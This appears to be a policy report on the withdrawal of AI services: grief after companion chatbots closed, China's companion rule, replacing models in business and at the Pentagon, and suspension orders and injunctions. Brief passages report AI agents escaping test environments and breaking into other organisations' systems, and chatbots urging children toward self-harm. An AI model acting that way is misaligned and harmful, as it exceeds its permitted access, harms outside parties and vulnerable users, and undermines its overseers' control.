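De Freitas and colleagues treated the removal as a natural experiment, an event that researchers can study although they did not arrange it. They proposed that people care about a companion's "identity continuity", or how consistent its personality seems over time. If it suddenly behaves differently, especially in intimate conversations, users may conclude that the original is gone. The results fit this idea, as users who perceived a break in identity tended to mourn the old companion and value the new one less.

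The researchers also found that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and mourned its loss more than the loss of other products. In their hypothesis, the researchers listed apps, voice assistants, cars and game characters as comparisons. Users presumably had to imagine many of these losses, and people often overestimate how long a loss will hurt.

The study can't easily separate the update's effects from those of other events that month, because Luka changed the app for everyone and left no unaffected group of users. The researchers note that Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times after the first update.

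### Grief after other closures and updates

Companies made the changes in the following studies themselves, so these studies are evidence about losing a companion and not about regulation.

The communication researcher Jaime Banks interviewed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it shut down in 2023. Some had distanced themselves from their companion in advance, and others had explained the shutdown to it. One planned a last scene of the two holding hands on a sofa until the servers went off. According to ifanr, most described the closure as a complicated emotional and technical event, and some described it as a death. People who agree to talk about a closure are probably more attached than the average user, so the study can't show how common such grief is.

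*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a larger study, also from 2026, of 30 disruptions across several companion services. The study tracked Reddit posts and found immediate increases in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several of these reactions were worse where users had lost continuity with their companion or had little support during the change. Reddit posts overrepresent upset people, who have more reason to write after a disruption, and a rise in posts about suicide may include users checking on one another. Still, a pattern across 30 disruptions is stronger evidence than the reaction of one forum.

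*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of discussions in large companion communities, adds a reason to be careful with partial restorations. Users who blamed the company and believed the change was reversible got stuck trying to repair their companion, sometimes for a long time. Users who had chosen to end the relationship and knew it was final found closure more easily. Luka's restoration of erotic role-play gave existing users back what they had lost, but it may also have taught people on other services to keep waiting for a reversal.

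### What China's rule requires

China's internet regulator published a draft of the rule on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final version followed on 10 April and took effect on 15 July. The table is based on a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | Provider's duty |
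| --- | --- |
| Dependence | Must not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer; must not aim to replace social contact |
| Manipulation | Must not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other companion services for children under 14; a special mode with options such as time limits |
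| Crises | Help users who show clear signs of suicide or self-harm, and contact their guardian or emergency contact |
| Long sessions | A reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Chat history | Let users copy and delete it |
| Closing a service | Tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a prompt notice |
| Safety assessment | Before launch, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

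Adults may still have a virtual partner under these terms. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that the rule encourages companions for elderly people. The rule's crisis duty is slightly lighter than some coverage suggested. The Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) said a human must take over the conversation when a user shows signs of self-harm, but the final text requires only "necessary measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

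The fines are tiny for a company like ByteDance. They go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much bigger threat.

### Why the companies closed more than they had to

Tencent removed the relevant feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close all the "agents" in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July. These customised chatbots, many of them made by users, included study helpers as well as romantic companions. ByteDance gave a product adjustment as the reason in Doubao's notice, according to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026).

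A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the rule was the direct cause. Doubao could not check its huge and varied collection of user-made characters. Removing only the obvious companions would have missed ordinary tools, such as a partner for practising spoken English, that some users had trained to act as romantic partners.

Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, gave National Business Daily two further reasons: compliance was expensive, and the rule did not make clear how much emotional interaction would bring a chatbot within its scope. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already warned that the draft's burden would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version exempts work assistants and educational tools only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so it could still cover a language-tutoring chatbot that a user had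 turned into a virtual boyfriend.

ByteDance stayed in the companion business with Maoxiang, a separate app that had about 257,000 daily users in May, enough to require a safety assessment. MiniMax, whose companion app Xingye was slightly larger, told the Economic Observer that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes. Both companies thus considered it possible to run companions under the rule, at least in a dedicated app. A lawyer quoted in the same article thought that separating companions from a general assistant was the cleanest solution.

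The companies may also have had financial reasons for the closures. Users could chat with Doubao's agents for free, while voice and images had made each conversation more expensive to run. ByteDance had begun charging for some Doubao features in late June, with an emphasis on office work. Although the rule clearly prompted the closures, the companies decided how much to close.

ByteDance and Alibaba also decided when to tell their users, and gave them about an eighth of the 96 days' notice they had received themselves. They may have spent the earlier months working out whether they could comply, but they could still have warned users in April or May that the characters might have to be removed. Alibaba's users had even less time, because Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents closed on 10 July, about a week after the announcement.

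### What users could save, and where they went

Nobody has published how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, but these figures count all users of each app. In May 2024, when Doubao was far smaller, it had more than 8 million agents, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Many of these agents were not companions, and some people had made several.

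*豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (王, 2026) reports that Qwen users who updated the app could export their conversations and view their characters' settings. They could not open the old chats once the service closed. Doubao kept the chats readable until 15 October but offered no way to download everything at once. Users had to take screenshots or select messages and share them as text. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with her companion. If selecting each message took two seconds, saving them all would have taken over 19 hours.

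The duty to let users copy their chat history took effect on the day Doubao's agents closed. Letting users select messages one by one may satisfy the rule's wording, which does not mention a bulk download, but it is not much use to someone with two years of conversations.

Doubao suggested that users move to Maoxiang, which could import some of their data but not their companion's memories of past conversations. One user gave up on Maoxiang because of its different interface and its advertisements. The app also stopped her conversations after 15 to 20 minutes unless she waited, watched an advertisement or subscribed for 25 yuan a month, the Economic Observer reported. Other people uploaded their chat histories to rival apps, and some deleted Doubao or Qwen in protest, according to the Associated Press. There are no figures for how many people tried each option or stayed with a new companion.

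The evidence of distress consists mostly of interviews. The Associated Press reported the grief of Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her companion over two years and never got to say goodbye. Sixth Tone spoke to a 24-year-old student, also surnamed Li, who had lost a character modelled on one from a video game. The two articles may describe the same person, since the age and the two-year length of the relationship match. On the day the rule took effect, 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer website. Some were about billing or other apps, so the total is a poor measure of how many people the closures harmed.

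### Was withdrawal justified?

The strongest evidence for intervening concerns children. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that a companion app kept sending sexual messages to a girl after she gave her age as 10, and encouraged her to cut her wrists. An executive who had looked into several companion companies told the Economic Observer that one product was aimed at girls in the second year of middle school in smaller cities, and that users stayed for two or three hours at a time. Other apps let children skip the youth mode with one tap. These are good reasons to immediately stop offering virtual partners to minors.

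Survey figures are less helpful. Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) cites a study of more than 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, in which about 13% used AI so much that it disrupted their lives. In another survey, over a fifth of students said they wanted to talk only to AI when something troubled them. Both figures suggest a real problem, but neither is specifically about companion apps. A child who prefers AI to people may also have nobody suitable to talk to.

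The same question arises for adults. In a study of 1,131 users of the American service Character.AI, people who used it mainly for companionship, used it heavily and told it more about themselves tended to have lower well-being, especially if they had few friends. They may have turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, or using it may have made them lonelier. If they were lonely first, closing the service would take away a comfort without addressing their loneliness. In *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI.

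Chen's case supports both sides. She had modelled her companion on an ex-boyfriend, hoping to say things she had kept to herself. She found that it made her cling to the past, and she considered her use an addiction. But the sudden closure did not end it. She joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried Maoxiang and then paid another service for a new copy of her ex.

Gradual change would have been better for most adults. ByteDance and Alibaba could have stopped new sign-ups for companions, closed romantic characters to minors and given adults a few months to finish using their companions. Children who registered with an adult's details would still have been exposed. The companies would also have had to spend money and meet the new rule in the meantime, unless regulators had granted them a transition period. For an app that had encouraged self-harm, closing quickly would still be right.

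Altering a companion instead of closing it can also upset people. 程 found a complaint from a user who claimed to be a minor and had paid for a companion, but the app kept forcing changes to the companion's personality. If the user was a minor, the app should not have offered a romantic companion, but it could have explained the change and refunded the money.

### What a humane wind-down would include

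Users need time to talk to the companion as well as to read old messages. Doubao let users read old messages for three months but ended conversations after less than two weeks. Soulmate's users could plan a last conversation because they knew when the servers would shut down. No study has tested how long the period for conversation should be, and a very long one could deepen dependence, so a month or two seems a reasonable starting point for adults. The company should also give a final date and keep to it, since uncertainty about whether the companion will return seems to prolong the distress.

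A good export would include the whole chat history, the character's settings and any notes stored by the memory system in a single download. ByteDance owned both Doubao and Maoxiang, so it could probably have transferred more than it did. Even a complete transfer would not guarantee the same personality. Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with about 12 million monthly users, also lets people export their data but has not promised that their characters will continue on another service.

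Some users will need human help. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that people can recover only when others acknowledge their distress, and that platforms should give them ways to mourn. A company could at least write to its heaviest users before it closes the service and tell them where to find support. China's rule requires providers to intervene when a user shows signs of suicide risk, but a provider is unlikely to notice those signs once it has ended the conversations.

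Moving a companion can also affect people who never agreed to be part of it. Chen had uploaded recordings of her former boyfriend's voice. If an export included them, she could give his voice to another company, so a provider could reasonably leave the recordings out unless he consented.

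## How businesses keep working when a model is withdrawn

Programmers can usually point a business product at another model within minutes. They then have to test whether the product still works, because replacing the model can change how the rest of it works, as with a companion chatbot. The company also has to check whether its obligations to customers, and sometimes to a regulator, allow the change. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude in 2026, although the government had planned for six.

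### What fails, in order

API calls fail first, because each request names a model and returns an error once the provider withdraws that model. The fix is usually to change the model name and perhaps open a new account. Some software picks a replacement automatically, which keeps the product running on a model that nobody has checked. After the June shutdown of Fable 5, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies record when they stopped using the model and what they used instead.

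A company's prompts may also fail when it switches models, because developers often adjust a product's standing instructions to one model by trial and error. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers shortened prompts for one small model at a time and then ran them on others. Prompts shortened for Google's Gemma 2 averaged 96.7% across five other models on a measure of how well the output met the prompt's requirements. Prompts shortened for some other models did much worse when moved, and heavier shortening made the problem worse. A company that trims its prompts to save money may therefore make them harder to move to another model.

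Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) work for Verint, a customer-service software company that had to replace Claude 3 Haiku before the model was retired. The company's product answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, they report that the old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it.

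The format of the answers caused more trouble. Verint's software expects XML, a structured text format that other programs can read. Two OpenAI models could not produce it consistently, so Verint rejected them. A third model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had a similar problem until the team added examples to the prompt. Tool use can fail in the same way, because a model operates a search engine or a payment system by writing a request in an exact format. A payment system can't process a request that is missing an account number, for example.

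An agent's memory may also need rebuilding. *MIGRO* (2026) is designed so that stored memories remain usable after a change of model. Five of the systems it was compared with had to reprocess the full history for each new model. A company can't reprocess that history if it kept only the processed memories and not the original records.

### Testing and permission

Quality tests take longer than any of these repairs. Verint started with eleven models that had passed its internal checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. It rejected the two that failed on format, three more because they were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one because it was too slow.

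Even measuring accuracy was difficult. Verint used another AI model to mark the answers, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check its marking. On Verint's own test questions, the best automatic marker accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If a marker with those error rates accepts 85% of one model's answers and 75% of another's, the true accuracies are about 90% and 71%, so a real gap of about 19 points looks like 10. Verint corrected for this statistically, but a team choosing a replacement overnight probably would not.

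Five models passed, but the most accurate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was unavailable in three of the four hosting regions that Verint listed outside the United States. Qwen3-32B was available in all four but could not process files. Verint therefore needed two replacements, Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for files. The pair was faster and cheaper than the old model and at least as accurate, so a forced change does not have to make a product worse. But Verint had notice of the retirement, and its product still worked while it ran the tests.

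A business may still need permission to use a replacement model that has passed its tests. A bank or hospital may have to repeat its security review. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data from the EU on a customer's behalf must get the customer's authorisation before it brings in another data processor. If the customer has given general authorisation in advance, the company must still tell the customer about the change and allow a chance to object. The business may also have promised a certain accuracy, a response time or storage in a particular country in its contracts. Greenberg Traurig told clients to check such commitments before rerouting work to another model, even one from the same provider.

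### Ways to prepare

| Preparation | What keeps working | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested fallback model | The whole product, perhaps slightly worse | Repeating the tests when the prompt or either model changes |
| Routing among several providers | Most requests, with no manual switch | Testing several models; the router can itself fail |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The product, even if outside providers stop | Hardware and staff; often a weaker model |
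| Reduced service without AI | Parts that never needed the model, such as search | Users do more of the work |
| Manual work | The most urgent cases | Slow; staff lose practice |

Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that routing requests to another model requires engineering and design changes, because models behave differently. Forrester also advises companies to ask their software vendors which models each tool contains and whether the vendors have tested their own fallbacks.

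Business Reporter argues that companies should have a tested fallback to a model they can host themselves. The cost depends on the model's size. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes and needs two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Renting them would cost about $420,000 a year, assuming $3 per chip per hour. Qwen3-32B needs about 64 gigabytes and fits on one chip, which would cost about $26,000 a year at the same rate. A company could instead store GLM-5.2's weights and rent the servers only during a suspension. Renting them for eighteen days would cost about $21,000, if servers were still available when other companies wanted them too.

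A reduced service is cheaper and needs less maintenance. Verint's product retrieves relevant documents before the model writes an answer. If no model were available, it could show call-centre staff the documents so they could find the answer themselves. Someone would have to build that option in advance.

### Why fallbacks fail together

Steptoe, a law firm, concluded from the events of June that nothing critical should depend on a single model. A second model only helps if it keeps working when the first one fails. If two models are each unavailable on 1% of days and their failures are unrelated, both will be out on the same day about once every 27 years. If half of each model's failures have a cause that also stops the other, both will be out nearly two days a year.

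Buying the same model from a second cloud company did not protect businesses in June. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got Fable 5 back only after Anthropic had restored it on its own platforms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Switching to another Anthropic model worked, but it would not have helped a Pentagon office, which had to stop using all Anthropic products.

Two American providers can also share a legal risk. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that a few companies under US law provide access to the most capable models, and that the US government can withdraw a model from every foreign customer at a few hours' notice. A British bank that uses Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its fallback is protected against a fault at Anthropic, but much less so against a change in American export policy. Running an open-weight model on its own machines avoids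 dependence on American providers, but the bank could still be banned from using the model.

Fallbacks can also fail because everyone needs them at once. Suppose three providers each handle 100 requests a second and have capacity for 120. If one stops, the others can take only 40 of its 100 requests each second. The other 60 wait or fail, and software that automatically retries them adds to the load. Reserved capacity would help, but it costs money even when unused. The June shutdown was only a mild test of this problem because Fable 5 was so new.

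### What an 18-day suspension might cost

A hypothetical insurance office uses an AI model to produce work worth $50,000 per working day. By hand, its staff produce 60% as much, so each working day without AI costs the office $20,000. The suspension lasts 18 days, as the June export controls did, and 12 of them are working days. With any replacement model, the staff produce 5% less than they did with the original.

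If the office has no fallback model, it needs eight working days to choose, test and approve a replacement. If it has a fallback but hasn't tested it, the contract and account are already in place, but it needs three days to fix prompts and formats. If it has tested the fallback, it switches before work starts.

| | No fallback | Untested fallback | Tested fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working days without AI | 8 | 3 | 0 |
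| Output lost on those days | $160,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Output lost on the replacement | $10,000 | $22,500 | $30,000 |
| Total lost output | $170,000 | $82,500 | $30,000 |
| Yearly cost of readiness | $0 | $2,000 | $40,000 |

The untested fallback saves $87,500 in a suspension, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a suspension is above about 2%. The tested fallback saves $140,000 compared with having none, so it pays for itself if the chance is above about 29%. It costs $38,000 more than the untested one and saves another $52,500, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance is above 72%, and few offices face a risk close to that.

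Suspensions alone therefore don't justify the tests in this example, but other events, such as model retirements, might. Verint has to replace a retiring model in each of its products about once a year. If the insurance office would spend $30,000 of the $40,000 on tests for retirements anyway, the tested fallback becomes cheaper than the untested one once the yearly chance of a suspension reaches about 15%. The table also leaves out the cost of mistakes. An untested model may return well-formatted but wrong answers, and a single badly handled claim could cost more than all the tests.

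The results depend heavily on how much the office relies on AI. The 40% daily loss is well above the 6.4% that Bonabi and colleagues estimated for Italian programmers in 2023. At 6.4%, twelve days without any AI would cost $38,400, less than one year of readiness. If the tested fallback had a one-in-four chance of failing along with the main model, the yearly suspension risk would have to be 38% instead of 29% for the fallback to be worth having.

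### What contracts and rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan the transfer and test the plan sufficiently. Before signing a contract, they must also consider whether they could easily replace the provider. These duties could well cover a model that screens payments for fraud, but probably not one that drafts marketing emails.

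DORA also requires contracts for such services to include a transition period, during which the provider keeps serving the bank while it moves elsewhere. This helps if a provider fails or the bank wants to leave, but it would have helped little on 12 June, because Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign customers, whatever it had promised them. Commercial contracts also commonly excuse a supplier that stops to obey the law. A bank would therefore need its tested alternative ready on the day of such an order.

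Most other businesses have no comparable rule. After June, lawyers advised businesses to list every model they use, which is sensible, but the list quickly becomes outdated when vendors change models without announcing it. Contracts that require vendors to announce such changes would help.

### The Pentagon's seven months without a quick replacement

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented example of a large organisation replacing a model it had used for years. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first frontier model approved for classified government networks, according to Mayer Brown (2026). In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

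On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. A Pentagon memo of 5 March set a limit of 180 days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also describes agencies that moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once. The health department had already announced that it was disabling Claude when it told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

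| | Pentagon designation | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to move | Up to six months | None |
| How long customers had used the product | Since 2024 | Three days |
| Other Anthropic models | Also excluded | Still available |
| Could Anthropic switch it off? | No, according to the court | Yes |

The last row helps explain why a transition was possible. Once the copies of the model that Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon were running, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut them down. The Pentagon could therefore keep using them while it looked for replacements.

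According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, an anonymous source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, said that swapping the models was simple. It took longer to disconnect Claude from each system separately and put every replacement through a security review. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that installing even Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that users, who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes, might miss the different ones a new model makes.

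Replacing Anthropic's tools at the Pentagon took longer than officials first expected. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer indicated that the change could take more than a month (Digital Watch, *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*). By June the work was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported, and the deadline for removing the software was 29 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said it was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The Pentagon had originally planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems, according to the Korean outlet iNews24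 (2026), citing the BBC.

It is less clear how much the military's work suffered. Michael said that users of Maven, a system for analysing intelligence data, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. But he had led the negotiations against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, and the Pentagon appears to have published no comparison. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", which is more persuasive because it reflects badly on his own department.

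The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was legal. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She blocked the designation under one law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk.

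On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the ruling would come after the Pentagon had finished moving away from Anthropic.

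Defence contractors had to act before the courts had settled the dispute. TechNews reported in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) that the Air Force's research laboratory had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, four weeks before the Pentagon's deadline. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Dropping them is simpler than keeping Claude for civilian work and proving that no military project uses it, but the contractor also loses Claude as a fallback for its other customers.

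## How suspension orders are written and how services can comply narrowly

An authority that suspends a service decides how much notice to give, which users and functions to cover, and what the provider must do to end the suspension. The Pentagon, for example, had six months to stop using Claude, while Fable 5's customers had a few hours. The provider then has to identify the users covered by the order, and if it can't tell them from its other users, it has to cut off everyone.

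### The orders compared

| Case | Legal basis | Notice | Scope | Published reasons | Conditions for return | Duration | Route of appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, Italy | GDPR limit on processing | None | All data of people in Italy | Full order | Set in June: age gate, better privacy information | About four months | Court; 30 days to file, 60 from abroad |
| ChatGPT, Italy | GDPR limit on processing | None | All data of people in Italy | Full order | Seven measures, listed after 12 days | 29 days | As above |
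| DeepSeek, Italy | GDPR limit on processing | None; first questions two days earlier | All data of people in Italy | Full order | None | No end date | As above |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Non-binding recommendation | Agreed beforehand | New downloads | Statement, then findings | Follow Korean privacy law | 72 days | No order to appeal |
| Grok, Indonesia | Rules on prohibited online content | None known | Grok; which services is unclear | Announcement | Written commitments, agreed later | 22 days | General court review |
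| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | Two warnings, the first eight days earlier | Grok; which services is unclear | Announcement | Effective safeguards | 12 days | General court review |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime law | None known | Access to Grok | Announcement | Commitments, agreed later | 5 days | General court review |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | Export-control letter | 90 minutes, by phone | Foreign nationals; in effect everyone | None in detail | Agreed in private | 18 days | Within the department; narrow court review |
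| Companion services, China | New regulation | 96 days | Partners for minors; other companions on conditions | Full text, after a public draft | Safety assessment and other duties | Permanent | Against penalties, not the rule |

Five of the seven suspensions that have ended lasted less than 30 days, which is the time Italian law allows just for filing an appeal. Courts were therefore unlikely to rule on any of those five before it ended. The ChatGPT case is the only one in which an authority published a detailed list of conditions while the service was down. None of the orders seems to have exempted hospitals, security teams or other critical users from the start.

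The US letter was also much broader than the rule it cited. The rule covers military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied the restriction to foreign nationals everywhere, as Harvard Law Review points out. Anthropic could have blocked connections from those countries and kept serving most of its customers.

### Limits on processing under the GDPR

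Under the GDPR, every data-protection authority in the EU can warn a company, order it to change its practices by a deadline, stop it from sending data to another country, or limit its processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante went straight to a limit on processing in all three Italian cases.

The one-stop-shop rule, because of which the Garante lost its fine against OpenAI, restricts these powers. An authority other than the lead authority can act on its own only in urgent cases, and its measures last at most three months. To get a final measure quickly, it has to apply to the European Data Protection Board.

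The power covers only the use of personal data. That suited the complaint about DeepSeek's servers in China, but the power is awkward to use against a chatbot that sends sexual messages to children or helps hackers.

### The European Commission's power over models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act against general-purpose AI models, which companies build many different products on. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For finished AI systems, the EU's AI Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching new customers and recall as disabling it for those who already have it. The terms presumably mean much the same for models.

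Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The Act encourages fixing a model before taking it off the market but doesn't require it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding and close the matter. The Commission can order the provider to reduce risks only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. For withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", and it sets no expiry date for the measure and no test for when the model can return.

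According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers have the procedural rights that an earlier EU regulation gives companies facing product-safety measures. Under that regulation, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

The Garante's order against ChatGPT left Microsoft's Bing chatbot running on an OpenAI model. Recalling a model would affect far more products, because it would presumably remove the model from every product in the EU that used it.

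The Commission has not yet used the power. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, and formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

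It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have contested its reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Even so, recall would be an odd remedy, because withdrawing models from European customers would not have prevented accidents in the companies' own tests.

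### Florida's request for an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. U.S. states can seek one under their consumer-protection laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction and returned it to state court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)).

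On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, and other reports describe what he wants OpenAI to do:

- stop developing new models until a third party approves their guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
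- stop describing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate
- stop giving ChatGPT human traits, such as first-person language, and stop it from prolonging conversations

The Dominican Republic Post headline *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI’s ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026) overstates the request, because adults could keep using ChatGPT.

Florida supports its two biggest demands, a ban on minors and a halt to development, with different evidence. For the ban, it alleges that OpenAI breaks the federal children's privacy law and does too little to keep children out. For the halt, it cites hacking by OpenAI's agents, including a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and unauthorised access to an Australian health website. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order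 to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real harm.

Uthmeier also uses OpenAI's own warnings against it. Altman had told the UN Security Council days earlier that humanity could lose control of AI, and OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. Uthmeier argues in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable answer to the requested halt in development, because a company can want rules for its whole industry without wanting a court to stop it alone, but it doesn't address the complaint about children.

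No ruling appears to have been made public by early December. In federal courts, a party seeking such an order must show that it will probably win the case, it faces irreparable harm, the balance of hardship favours it and the order serves the public interest, according to a ruling on Docket Alarm (2025). Florida's courts use a similar test.

The ban on minors has a better chance of passing such a test, partly because OpenAI could limit it to Florida. Scribner suggests that the company could use location checks to change ChatGPT only in that state, or make the changes nationwide. A halt to development could not be limited this way because OpenAI develops its models for customers everywhere, so one county court would decide what the rest of the world can use.

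### Choosing the terms of an order

Authorities usually object to one thing a service does, and stopping only that function is often enough. Indonesia, for example, could have demanded that X switch off Grok's image editing and left people free to ask it questions. Illinois takes this approach in its law on AI therapy, which bars AI from treating patients independently but allows limited administrative uses. An authority is justified in stopping the whole service if the provider can't isolate the function, or if its filters keep failing. After X later restricted Grok, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from 29 of 43 prompts.

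In the Claude case, the government's choice of what to control mattered just as much. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on dangerous answers and on any access to the running model. A control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers never receive the weights. A control on dangerous answers would have required better filters. The Commerce Department restricted all access, which would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, and it and Anthropic disagreed about whether they were.

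South Korea's pause stopped only new users from downloading DeepSeek. This approach suits a service that people already depend on, if each additional user adds to the harm. It is too weak when the harm continues every time an existing user opens the app, as it did while DeepSeek was sending Korean users' prompts to Volcano. It also doesn't help when users harm other people. Closing Grok to new users would have left millions of existing users able to undress women in photographs.

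Whether to allow a wind-down period depends on how much harm the service would do during it. Suppose an immediate stop would cost users $50 million and a stop with 30 days' notice would cost them $20 million. The immediate stop is worthwhile only if the service would otherwise do more than $30 million of harm in those 30 days, or $1 million a day. Regulators can rarely put a price on the harm, but they can estimate how fast it is growing. ChatGPT had run without a proper privacy notice for four months, so another few weeks would probably have made little difference. Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January, so one day's notice then would have allowed about 160,000 more.

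Advance notice can also be dangerous. If the government had announced that Fable 5 would close in a month because spies could misuse it, any interested spies would have started misusing it at once. An authority can reduce this risk by immediately blocking new accounts and the riskiest function, while giving existing users time to leave.

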